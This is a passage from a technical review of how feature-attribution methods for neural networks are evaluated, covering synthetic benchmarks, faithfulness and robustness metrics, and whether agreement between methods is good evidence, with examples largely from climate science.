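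Shattering is a plausible explanation for the noisy maps of circles and squares, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the cause. Balduzzi and colleagues prove the theorem for fully connected networks before training, and expect training to reduce the effect. They also compare slopes at different inputs, whereas in a noisy map the slopes vary between neighbouring pixels of one input. The network in this test had fewer than ten layers, which is why Mamalakis and colleagues call shattering only a partial cause. They found much stronger noise in a network almost twice as deep, but that network also had a different task and far fewer training examples.

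Integrated Gradients did no better than Input×Gradient in this test, although averaging many slopes should reduce such noise. It averages only along the line from the blank image to the input, where every picture contains the same shapes at a different brightness.

### Zero inputs and shifted images

Input×Gradient has a built-in baseline of zero, so it always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero. The z and α1β0 rules do the same, because a neuron with no activity sends no signal. This helped in the circles and squares test because the true contribution of the background was zero.

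To see what would happen otherwise, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that shapes had a value of 0 and the background had a value of −1. They also changed the network so that its predictions stayed the same. A neuron in the first layer computes Σwᵢxᵢ + b, and if its bias b becomes b + Σwᵢ, it gives the same result as before:

Σwᵢ(xᵢ − 1) + b + Σwᵢ = Σwᵢxᵢ + b

The maps from Gradient, SmoothGrad, PatternAttribution, Deep SHAP and the composite rule with flat lowest layers hardly changed. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the other LRP rules gave very different maps. Most of these maps highlighted only the edges of the shapes and gave the insides a score of zero. A network trained from scratch on the shifted images produced similar results.

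Mamalakis and colleagues describe methods that always give zero inputs a score of zero as "ignorant to zero input" and warn that their maps can be misleading. But the true map in this experiment uses a baseline of −1 for every pixel, while Integrated Gradients used a baseline of 0. After the shift, an image of zeros is completely filled with shape. A pixel inside a shape has the same value in that image, so its correct contribution relative to that baseline is zero.

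The Integrated Gradients map therefore changed because the baseline was not shifted with the data, rather than because of an error in the method. With a baseline of −1, the differences from the baseline and the slopes along the path would be the same as before the shift, and so would the map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, in the experiment that inspired this one. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps before and after the shift when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moved with the data, but not when the baseline was zero.

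They also found that this baseline failed when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image and changed the biases to match. The pattern appeared in the maps because a uniform baseline can't reproduce a patterned shift. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would have restored the original map.

Input×Gradient and the z rule are harder to defend because they have no baseline setting. Input×Gradient has a simple fix, which is to multiply the slope by the input's difference from a chosen baseline instead of by its raw value.

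An explanation that stays the same after a shift can still be unfaithful. The flat rule passes this test because it ignores pixel values, which also means it can't distinguish a shape from the background beside it.

Mamalakis and colleagues give another example, a network that adds up the cosines of its features. They say that when every feature is 0, each one contributes cos(0) = 1, so a score of zero is misleading. But relative to a baseline of zero, each contribution is zero, because the input and the baseline are identical. The rule that feature i contributes Cᵢ(xᵢ) holds for a zero baseline only if Cᵢ(0) = 0, which is true of their temperature benchmark but not of cosines. They say in their conclusions that these methods may be more informative if users read the maps as relative to an image of zeros, which seems the better way to describe the problem.

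### References from the Lorenz equations

One way to avoid such mismatches is to calculate a separate right answer for each kind of method. In August 2026, Higgs and colleagues did this with the Lorenz-63 system, in which the variables x, y and z change at the rates

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

where σ, ρ and β are constants. The products xz and xy are interactions, which the temperature benchmark lacks. The researchers' network forecasts all three variables 0.25 time units ahead, so each explanation consists of nine scores, one for each input's effect on each output.

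The reference for Gradient is the set of true slopes of the future state, calculated from the equations. Putting these slopes into the Input×Gradient formula gives the reference for Input×Gradient and LRP. Putting them into the Integrated Gradients formula, with the mean state as the baseline, gives the reference for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

They compared seven methods with all three references at 500 states of the system. Methods generally did well on the reference built for them and badly on the others:

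| Measure | Against the method's own reference | Against another reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores with the right sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation between sizes of scores | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The correlations in the middle column exclude the LRP rule α1β0, which was an outlier. Its signed scores had a correlation of 0.68 with those of Input×Gradient, while the other two LRP rules reached 0.95. The researchers used α1β0 in only one layer of the network, so even limited use of the rule can change an explanation considerably.

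The results are good evidence that no single map can serve as the right answer for every method. They are weaker evidence that any of the methods is accurate, because each reference is a method's own formula applied to the true slopes instead of the network's. An accurate network will tend to produce a good match whatever the formula. Because Gradient calculates the network's slopes exactly, any mismatch with its reference comes from the network's error. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the network than about the methods. Higgs and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't solve the general problem of evaluating explanations.

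### Changing the input of a trained network

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took the right answer from the trained network instead of from the process that generated the data. They changed one part of the input at a time and recorded how far the output fell:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with part j changed)

Some tests use data designed so that changed inputs are as normal as the originals. One such dataset, FunnyBirds, contains artificial birds assembled from a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input for the network.

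The researchers reduced birds from 47 species to black-and-white silhouettes. They also turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. Their third dataset was a table with three features, each a number between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. In this table, they lowered one feature by a single step.

They tested nine methods, though not all of them on every kind of data. The table shows the overlap between the scores and the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE masks random regions many times and averages the results.

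| Data | Network's F1 score | Highest overlap | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.89 | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Time series | 0.63 | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.01 |
| Table | 0.98 | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

The low F1 score for time series is not a problem here, because the right answer describes the network itself.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable on all three kinds of data, and they see this as support for the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues. But what counts as the right explanation also differs between the kinds of data. For the table, it is a sensitivity, found by lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change in output. This is almost the same as measuring the slope, so Gradient was bound to do well. For the silhouettes, the right explanation is the effect of removing a whole wing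 or tail.

In the test behind the table, the network had to predict whether 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) plus two similar terms was more than 0.6. At x₁ = 1, the first term is at its peak, so its slope is zero, but it contributes 0.5 relative to a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients used that baseline, so it could describe the network correctly and still get a poor score.

Some of the other low scores may be due to the settings. KernelSHAP had only 25 samples per silhouette. For the time series, it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, which the researchers suggest as a reason for its failure. A method's rank also depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes but came first, with 0.93 out of 1, on a measure of how well a map separates relevant places from irrelevant ones.

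Defining the right explanation by removing one part at a time can also be questionable. If a network can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, removing just one might not change the output. Both would then count as having zero importance, although the network needs at least one of them. Shapley values would give them equal credit.

### The designed function and the trained network

A common objection to tests based on designed functions is that the true map describes the function, not the network trained on it. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that such maps can be trusted only for networks built by hand, because a trained network may not compute the intended function. This happened with Zhang and colleagues' network, which ignored the objects at the centre of its images.

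Mamalakis and colleagues accept that the function a network learns is never identical to the designed one. They argue that the comparison is fair only if the network learns the designed function almost perfectly, so they generated far more data than scientists usually have. The average of 0.8 for Integrated Gradients suggests that even a million maps were not quite enough.

The reply is stronger when deciding which of two methods is better. All the methods explained the same network, so a gap as large as the one between the composite rule and α1β0 is hard to attribute to training. The difference between 0.8 and 0.82 is too small to show which method is better.

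The true map for circles and squares may also misrepresent how the network works. It gives every pixel in a shape a contribution of the same size, but the task requires only the sign of the area difference, which the network might get by estimating the areas from the shapes' edges. A map with strong edges would then be right about the network but score lower. The composite rule produces smooth maps, so some of its advantage may come from their resemblance to the evenly coloured true map.

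Other tests rely on a similar assumption. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and counts any score on the background as an error, on the grounds that the background doesn't help to predict the shape. But a network may use the background as a suppressor variable, to correct what it computes from the shape's pixels.

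Building a network by hand removes this uncertainty, as does changing the inputs of a trained one. However, a method that does well on a hand-built network may do badly on a large trained network with less orderly weights.

### What a sum leaves out

The real climate certainly has interactions, which an additive function cannot include. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their function may not represent more complex physical problems. They say they wanted one usable example, not a model of every system, and that others can create new benchmarks by choosing different Cᵢ. They also point out that the highest outputs tended to occur with patterns like La Niña and the lowest with patterns like El Niño, as one might expect in a real regional climate. This makes the data more realistic, but no choice of Cᵢ can introduce interactions.

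This limitation is serious because the contribution methods disagree when inputs interact. Their similar scores in the temperature test are therefore little help in choosing between them for a function such as a²b.

However, if interactions were added, there would no longer be a unique right answer, since the credit for a joint effect can be divided in several ways. The circles and squares test already has this problem. Whether a pixel counts for or against "squares" depends on its neighbours, so the true map is not a sum of functions of single pixels, although Mamalakis and colleagues present it as one. Giving each pixel +1 or −1 is a sensible convention for dividing the credit.

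The choice of baseline is also explicit in both benchmarks. In the temperature test, zero is a very natural baseline because it is the climatological average and produces an average output. Comparing a map with last year's map x′ instead would require recalculating the true contributions as Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(xᵢ′), which is easy because the functions Cᵢ are known.

### Different networks, different rankings

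Input×Gradient was among the best methods for temperature maps, with a correlation of about 0.8, but reached only 0.5–0.6 for circles and squares. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that no method is best for all tasks and networks. For convolutional networks, they lean towards Deep SHAP and the composite rule (with or without flat lowest layers). They also recommend looking at several methods together.

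The change in ranking can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the tests also differ in whether the inputs are continuous or binary, whether the network predicts a quantity or a class, and how closely the true map describes what the network learned. But there is other evidence that architecture matters. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that an LRP rule that partly accounts for negative signals worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Nishankar and colleagues' comparison of convolutional networks with transformers also suggests that architecture matters.

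Results that follow from a method's formula carry over to new networks much better than rankings of methods do. The α1β0 rule gives all features the same sign in any network where every layer uses it, and Input×Gradient always gives a zero input a score of zero. The composite rule's correlation of 0.8–0.9, however, was measured on one small network that compared areas.

Scientists can repeat the test on their own architecture with the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2022), which contains the temperature maps, outputs and true contributions. They can train a network on the maps and outputs, then check which methods recover the contributions. It would be wise to include a method that is exact for additive functions, such as Occlusion with a zero baseline. If that method also scores badly, the network probably hasn't learned the designed function,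 and little can be concluded about the methods from the other scores.

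## Scoring explanations when the right one is unknown

Scientists don't know how much each input truly contributed to a real forecast, so they can't check an explanation against the true contributions. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that need only the network, the data and the explanation. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) brought these scores to climate science and grouped them by five properties that people might want an explanation to have: robustness, faithfulness, randomisation, complexity and localisation.

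### What each score assumes

In the formulas below, e(x) is the vector of scores that a method gives for the input x, and ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v.

Robustness is stability under small changes to the input. One measure, the Local Lipschitz Estimate, adds small random changes δ and takes the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

max over δ of ‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

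A low estimate of how fast the explanation changes with the input counts as good, so a method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect 0. This assumes that similar inputs should have similar explanations, which is wrong wherever the network itself changes quickly. For the function x(3 − x), Gradient correctly returns 3 − 2x, so the estimate is 2 because the curve bends, not because the method is unstable.

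Faithfulness measures mask features and check whether the output responds as the scores imply. Faithfulness Correlation masks random sets S of features and compares the sum of their scores with the drop in output:

corr over S of [ Σ_{i in S} eᵢ(x), f(x) − f(x with S masked) ]

One measure, whose best value is 1, assumes that a feature's score should predict the effect of masking it, and that the scores of several features add up. Scores can't always add up when features interact. Another measure, ROAD (Remove and Debias), masks the highest-scoring features first, from 1% of features up to 50%, and records how often the network still predicts the same class. The faster this rate falls, the more faithful the explanation.

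Randomisation is the response to random changes in the network's weights. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test perturbs the L layers in turn and averages the correlation between the old and new explanations:

(1/L) Σ_l corr[ e(x) for f, e(x) for f_l ]

Here f_l is the network after perturbing layer l, and low values are good. The test detects methods whose maps only trace the input. But a method that returned new random numbers each time would also score almost perfectly.

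Complexity metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features. This is appropriate only if the network also relies on a few features, but a network that averages temperatures over the whole globe uses every grid point. Localisation metrics calculate the overlap between the highest-scoring features and a region that an expert expects to matter, so they measure plausibility.

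### Networks that date temperature maps

Bommer and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on a task from earlier work by Labe and Barnes, in which a network identifies the decade a temperature map comes from. Each map shows one year's average temperature at 13,680 grid points, standardised at each point. The maps come from 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080 with one climate model. The network outputs a probability for each of 20 decades. A fully connected network chose the right decade for 67% of test maps and a small convolutional network for 71%.

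Four of the methods measure sensitivity: Gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad (which adds noise to the weights instead of the input) and FusionGrad (which adds noise to both). The other six measure contribution: Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP, and LRP with the z, α1β0 and composite rules. The researchers used the composite rule only on the convolutional network, since it reduces to the z rule on the other network.

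The measures have different scales, so the researchers converted them to skill scores, as weather forecasters do. If q is a method's score and r is the score of an explanation made of random numbers, the skill is 1 − q/r when a perfect score is 0, and (q − r)/(1 − r) when a perfect score is 1. A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than random. For the randomisation test, they kept the random explanation fixed, because an explanation that never changes does worst on that test.

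The table shows the average skill over 50 explanations of the fully connected network.

| Property | Skill |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85–0.93 for every method |
| Faithfulness | Up to 0.6 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z rule; up to 0.42 for α1β0; lower for sensitivity methods |
| Complexity | Low on one measure; up to 0.47 on the other, with contribution methods ahead |
| Localisation | Low for every method |
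| Randomisation (weights) | 0.58–0.99, with sensitivity methods ahead and α1β0 last |

The methods had nearly the same robustness scores on this network, but their scores varied widely on the convolutional network, where the composite rule ranked first. Faithfulness and randomisation scores followed broadly similar patterns on both networks.

For localisation, the researchers drew a box over the North Atlantic, where the simulations contain a well-known patch of cooling. They measured each method's skill as the share of the top-scoring 10% of grid points that lie inside the box. When they compared the two networks, no method had a skill above 0.33. They suggest that the box had the wrong size or position, but part of the reason is that the box holds only about 4% of all the points. Even a map that ranked every point in the box first would have a skill of only about 0.4, which is not far above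 0.33.

### Opposite signs in the North Atlantic

On the map for 2068, Deep SHAP and the z rule shared features over Australia and the Antarctic but gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic. The same North Atlantic temperatures therefore counted as evidence for the predicted decade under one method and against it under the other. Labe and Barnes had identified this region as important to their network, so a climate scientist would want to know which sign is right.

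Both methods used a baseline of zero, the average temperature at each point, so the baseline doesn't explain the conflict. Bommer and colleagues attribute it to the calculations. They treat the z rule as equivalent to Input×Gradient, which uses the slope at the input, whereas Deep SHAP uses differences from the baseline. Input×Gradient can give a contribution the wrong sign when a function curves, as it did for x(3 − x). Deep SHAP may therefore have the correct sign here, although it is also an approximation.

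Bommer and colleagues instead chose the z rule because of its scores, and concluded that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic and its cooling patch. The scores are weak support for this conclusion because they are averages over whole maps and many predictions, and none measures whether an explanation has the right sign in a particular region. A method could have the highest average faithfulness and still be wrong about the North Atlantic.

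### Faithfulness against randomisation

Bommer and colleagues found that contribution methods scored better on faithfulness and sensitivity methods on randomisation. They describe this as a trade-off and suggest using one method of each kind.

Half of the trade-off follows from the definitions. A contribution is the credit given to a grid point's present value, and masking the point removes that value, so sensitivity methods are bound to look less faithful on such a test, as Bommer and colleagues acknowledge.

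The other half may have a similarly simple cause. Input×Gradient multiplies the slope by the input, and the input stays the same when the weights change. If the slope were 2 at every grid point before randomisation and 5 afterwards, both maps would have exactly the pattern of the temperature map, and their correlation would be 1. Gradient doesn't multiply by the input, so it lacks this fixed factor. The trade-off therefore seems to be largely another consequence of the difference between sensitivity and contribution, and is weak evidence about which methods are well made.

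### Why the composite rule scored badly

The composite rule was the best method on the circles and squares, but here it had low faithfulness for a contribution method and the lowest localisation skill. Bommer and colleagues think it trades faithful detail for a simpler and more robust map.

There are at least three other possible reasons. The first is that the two studies used different versions of a method under the same name. The version in Bommer and colleagues' appendix, unlike Mamalakis and colleagues', omits α1β0 and has a special rule for the input layer that accounts for the lowest and highest values a feature can have.

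The tests also measure different things. The true map for circles and squares is evenly coloured, so that test may have favoured smooth maps. ROAD scores a map only on whether it ranks first the points whose removal changes the predicted decade, regardless of how smooth the map is.

Finally, the convolutional network that dated the temperature maps had only one convolutional layer, while the one that compared shapes was deeper. If noisy slopes are mainly a problem in deep networks, a smoother rule would help less in a shallow one. To tell how much each reason matters, someone would have to run both recipes and both tests on the same network.

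### Faithfulness scores that disagree

Bommer and colleagues' two faithfulness measures gave opposite results for the sensitivity methods. All had positive skill on ROAD but negative skill on Faithfulness Correlation, meaning they scored worse than random numbers.

The researchers attribute this to the difference between a point's original value and its replacement, which can reverse a correlation. For example, if a point in a linear network has a slope of 3 and its value changes from 0 to 0.5, the output rises by 1.5. Gradient's score is +3, but the drop in output is −1.5. The researchers drew replacements from between 0 and 1, while standardised temperatures average about 0, so a replacement was usually higher than the original and a positive slope usually went with a negative drop. Replacements between −1 and 0 would probably have made the correlation positive, with the same network and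 maps.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three measures on five tabular datasets. They explained neural networks with Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, each with four baselines, and added random explanations as a control. The measures were:

- ablation, which perturbs features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls
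- PGI (prediction gap on important features), the average change in output after adding noise to the top k features
- bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets

Ablation and PGI rank the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets, although Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus. Only bottleneck distance differs, and it measures similarity to other explanations, which they admit is not the same as faithfulness. Ablation and PGI diverge further down the rankings, but a user who wants only the best explanation would rarely notice.

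Their other experiments are more worrying. In one, they took exact explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between cases. This should steadily lower any sensible score, but only the ablation score fell steadily. In another, they used PGI to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients on a spam dataset with 57 features. The best-scoring baseline was examples of the opposite class for k up to 11, a sample of training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger k. There is no theoretical basis for deciding which k is right.

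Sarpong and Commey report a similar finding by Tomsett and colleagues, that the method ranked best by one measure is often ranked worst by another. They advise using several measures and reporting where these disagree.

Measures can disagree even without noise or arbitrary settings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, build a model with four features, A to D, that outputs 20 when all four are present. The table compares three explanations of that output. Infidelity is the average squared gap between each feature's score and the drop in output when only that feature is missing.

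| Scores of A, B, C, D | Infidelity (low is good) | Drop if only the top two remain (low is good) | Drop if the top two are missing (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of each individual feature, but its top two features, A and B, produce an output of only 1 by themselves. All nine numbers are correct, so more accurate measurement wouldn't settle which explanation is best.

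*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes testing faithfulness measures by their "diagnosticity", the probability that a measure rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. This requires pairs in which the better explanation is known, such as a method's explanation and a random one. A measure that does well on this test can be used to distinguish a useless explanation from a better one, but it may not be able to rank two good ones.

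### Inputs the network has never seen

When a measure masks half of a photograph, the network's output may fall because the network has lost its evidence or because the picture is unlike anything in its training data. Picard, Boissin and colleagues studied this problem in *Back to the Baseline* (2025). They scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 11 kinds of masking, including noise, blank values and shuffled pixels.

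The Deletion measure masks the highest-scoring pixels first, and its ranking of the methods depended heavily on the kind of masking. The Insertion measure starts from a fully masked image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Its ranking was much more stable, but that stability is misleading because about 80% of the score came from images far from the training data. Insertion therefore mostly favors methods whose highest-scoring pixels quickly make the image resemble the training data.

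No existing kind of masking solved the problem, because those that removed the most information also produced the least familiar images. Realistic replacements can restore the evidence they are meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the masked background, it adds more snow. They propose a masking image optimised for each network so that its last hidden layer is close to zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping images familiar, but each network needs its own masking image.

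Even if the masked inputs were familiar to the network, the scores would still depend on how features are masked. Han and colleagues' experiments showed that masking with zeros favours contribution methods and adding noise favours Gradient and SmoothGrad. Picard and colleagues prove that the same holds for the Deletion score of a linear model. In such a model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while the effect of added noise depends on the weight but not the value.

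### AXE: scoring without masking

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid masking altogether. They propose three principles for scoring explanations of tabular data:

- **Local contextualisation:** the score should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- **Model relativism:** it should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
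- **On-manifold evaluation:** it should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

Their score, AXE, treats an explanation as good if its top features are enough to predict the model's output. For a model that answers yes or no, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores for one case, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
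3. Predict the model's answer for the case from its answers for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every case, using each case's own top features, and record the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a model predicts yes whenever X₁ is above zero and does not use X₂, and the data form four equal clusters around (±2, ±2). If an explanation ranks X₁ first, nearly all of a point's nearest neighbours on X₁ have the same prediction, and AXE is close to 1. If it ranks X₂ first, about half of the nearest neighbours on X₂ have the other prediction, and AXE is about 0.5. PGI is 0 for both explanations unless the noise is large enough to push X₁ below zero, and noise that large often creates points outside the clusters.

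The main test used models built to hide bias. These models decide real cases by a protected feature, such as sex or race, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that the explanation names an irrelevant feature instead. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime, and wrote explanations by hand that each named one feature as the most important. AXE gave scores of at least 0.95 to explanations that named the protected feature and at most 0.77 to those that named an irrelevant one. PGI failed to give the explanation naming the protected feature a higher score for three of the ten models. PGU, which adds noise to the unimportant features, failed for seven.

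This result is useful to auditors, but the test was easy for AXE. Each model's answers on real cases depended on a single feature, so neighbours that matched on it almost always had the same answer. Whether the masking measures were wrong is also debatable, because the models do use the irrelevant feature on artificial inputs, and a model's decision strategy includes how it handles those inputs. AXE is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know how a bank treated its actual applicants, but not for an engineer worried about unusual inputs.

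Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, accept this consequence. They want similar explanations for models that differ only on unrealistic inputs, and different explanations for models that reach similar predictions by different mechanisms. AXE can't meet the second aim when the models' predictions on the dataset are identical, because it uses no other information about the models.

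The deeper assumption is that the most predictive features are the ones the model uses. If X₂ is almost a copy of X₁ and a network uses only X₁, an explanation that names X₂ scores nearly as well as the correct one. On a temperature map, an explanation could name almost any neighbouring grid point and still score well. The reverse error happens with a suppressor variable, which the network uses even though the variable can't predict the output by itself. With n = 1, an explanation that ranks such a feature first would score no better than guessing under AXE. AXE also ignores signs, so it couldn't resolve the dispute over the North Atlantic.

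### Fixing the question first

Some explanations can be rejected whatever the user wants to know. For example, a saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized can't be describing what the network learned. Choosing between two reasonable methods is harder, because every faithfulness measure is based on a particular definition of importance.

Shanklin and colleagues take an example from the notices US lenders must send to explain their main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score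 by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

A faithfulness score can't be used to decide whether the notice should divide up responsibility for the refusal or help applicants find errors worth correcting. The Shapley ranking is defensible for the first purpose, but the effect of changing one feature at a time is more useful for the second. Shanklin and colleagues point out that changing one feature at a time gives no credit to either of two problems when each is enough to trigger a penalty, because fixing just one changes nothing.

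Once the user has chosen what to ask about the network, scores are mainly useful for checking approximations, such as whether KernelSHAP used enough samples to come close to the exact Shapley values. Rawal and colleagues show that, for a wide class of measures based on altered inputs, the explanation with the best score is by definition the one that minimises the measure, so a user could calculate it directly. For example, a climate scientist who wants to know how the probability the network gives a decade would change if the North Atlantic returned to its average temperature can make that change and run the network again.

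## What agreement between methods is worth

When faithfulness scores can't settle which explanation is right, agreement between methods can look like the next best evidence. A scientist who sees several attribution maps highlight the same patch of ocean might argue:

1. Several methods highlight this region.
2. They would be unlikely to do so if the network ignored it.
3. So the network probably uses it.

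Explanations can look alike without agreeing by the usual measures. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show several explanations of one film-review sentence that highlight roughly the same words. The average Kendall's tau between them was only 0.01, because tau compares how the explanations rank every word, while a reader notices the few most strongly highlighted.

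Most of the argument's weight rests on the second premise, which holds only if the methods don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### One computation under several names

Some methods agree because they are the same calculation. In ReLU networks, this is true of Input×Gradient and the z rule of LRP, provided that the z rule counts each neuron's bias in its denominator. Ancona and colleagues prove it by rewriting the z rule as each input times a modified gradient, which replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function with the neuron's output divided by its input. A ReLU that receives 4 returns 4, so the slope and the ratio are both 1. If it receives −4, it returns 0, and both are 0. With sigmoid neurons, the ratio can become very large when the input is near zero, and the two methods produce different maps.

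Deep Taylor Decomposition and the α1β0 rule are another such pair. Deep Taylor approximates each neuron's relevance by a straight line, starting from a reference point where the relevance is almost zero. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) finds that point by turning down only the inputs that send positive signals. Those inputs share the relevance in proportion to their signals, and the unchanged inputs get none, which is the α1β0 rule. Excitation Backprop uses the same formula. Deep Taylor and α1β0 can differ at the first layer, where *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* gives Deep Taylor separate rules.

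The twelve methods that Mamalakis and colleagues tested on circles and squares included both pairs, so they produced at most ten different maps. The Deep Taylor and α1β0 maps agreed perfectly, but both had the signs wrong because they marked every shape as supporting the network's answer.

Methods like these can even agree in giving credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. Suppose one hidden neuron computes h₁ = s + c, another computes h₂ = c, and the output is h₁ − h₂, which always equals s. With s = 3 and c = 2, the output is 3. The α1β0 rule drops the negative signal from h₂, gives all 3 units to h₁, and then passes 1.8 to s and 1.2 to c. Deep Taylor gives the same scores, and Excitation Backprop splits the credit in the same proportion. Input×Gradient correctly gives c a score of zero, but a majority vote among the four methods would still give c credit.

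### Shared ingredients

Methods with different formulas can share much of their calculation. Ancona and colleagues show that a feature's Occlusion score is its value times the average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its value. The Integrated Gradients score with a zero baseline is the same except that all the features move together. DeepLIFT averages the slope neuron by neuron, which is why *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes one version of it as layer-wise Integrated Gradients.

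These three methods and Input×Gradient all multiply by the same input. If the temperature anomaly at one grid point is unusually large, they will all tend to highlight that point, even if the network responds to it weakly.

Methods that work backwards through a network also all rely on its pattern of active neurons. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) argues that in deep convolutional networks, this pattern and the inputs selected by the pooling layers determine the LRP map, whichever class is being explained. If so, several backward methods could highlight a dog when used to explain the score for "cat".

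Text classifiers show the effect of shared calculations. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations of an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) and DistilBERT (a small transformer) on five datasets. Two of the methods, Grad-SHAP and Deep SHAP, approximate Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The table shows the range of Kendall's tau over the five datasets.

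| Methods compared | What they share | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP | Calculation | 0.65–0.97 | 0.39–0.55 |
| DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP | Calculation | 0.58–0.87 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep SHAP | Goal | 0.22–0.81 | 0.04–0.18 |

On DistilBERT, two approximations of the same quantity hardly agreed, while methods with similar code agreed moderately. Agreement can therefore depend more on how programmers implemented the methods than on the network.

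### Counting votes

Suppose a scientist assigns a probability of 0.5 to the network using a region. Each method highlights the region with probability 0.8 if the network uses it and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the methods' errors are independent, each method that highlights the region multiplies the odds that the network uses it by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

| Independent votes | Odds | Probability that the network uses the region |
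|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 0.95 |

Three maps from Occlusion, Input×Gradient and the z rule count as at most two votes in a ReLU network, so the probability is at most 0.88. Three maps from α1β0, Deep Taylor and Excitation Backprop count as one vote, so the probability is 0.73.

Methods that don't highlight the region are evidence too. Each independent one multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, so one such method lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.84, and a second lowers it to 0.61. A paper that prints only the three maps that agree will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

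Partly dependent methods can mislead as much as duplicate ones. Suppose that in one of every ten regions the network doesn't use, an artefact such as an unusually large input value makes every method highlight the region. In the other nine, each method highlights the region independently with probability 2/9, which keeps its overall rate at 0.3. Three votes now give a probability of 0.82 that the network uses the region, less than two independent votes did. Ten unanimous votes give only 0.52, because ten methods that each miss a fifth of the regions in use would rarely all highlight one by chance, so unanimity starts to suggest the artefact.

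Nobody knows what the rates given here as 0.8 and 0.3 would be for a real climate network. Researchers could estimate them on a benchmark with known answers, but they would also need to record how often two methods make the same mistake.

"Ignored" can mean that a feature has no effect on the output or that it has little effect. If it has no effect, Gradient, Occlusion and exact interventional Shapley values all give it zero, so a non-zero score from any one of them proves some dependence, whether or not the others agree. But almost every pixel has some effect on a large network, so agreement between methods would have to show whether a region matters much. That depends on how the user measures importance, and methods that measure it differently aren't testing the same claim.

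### Robustness in the philosophy of science

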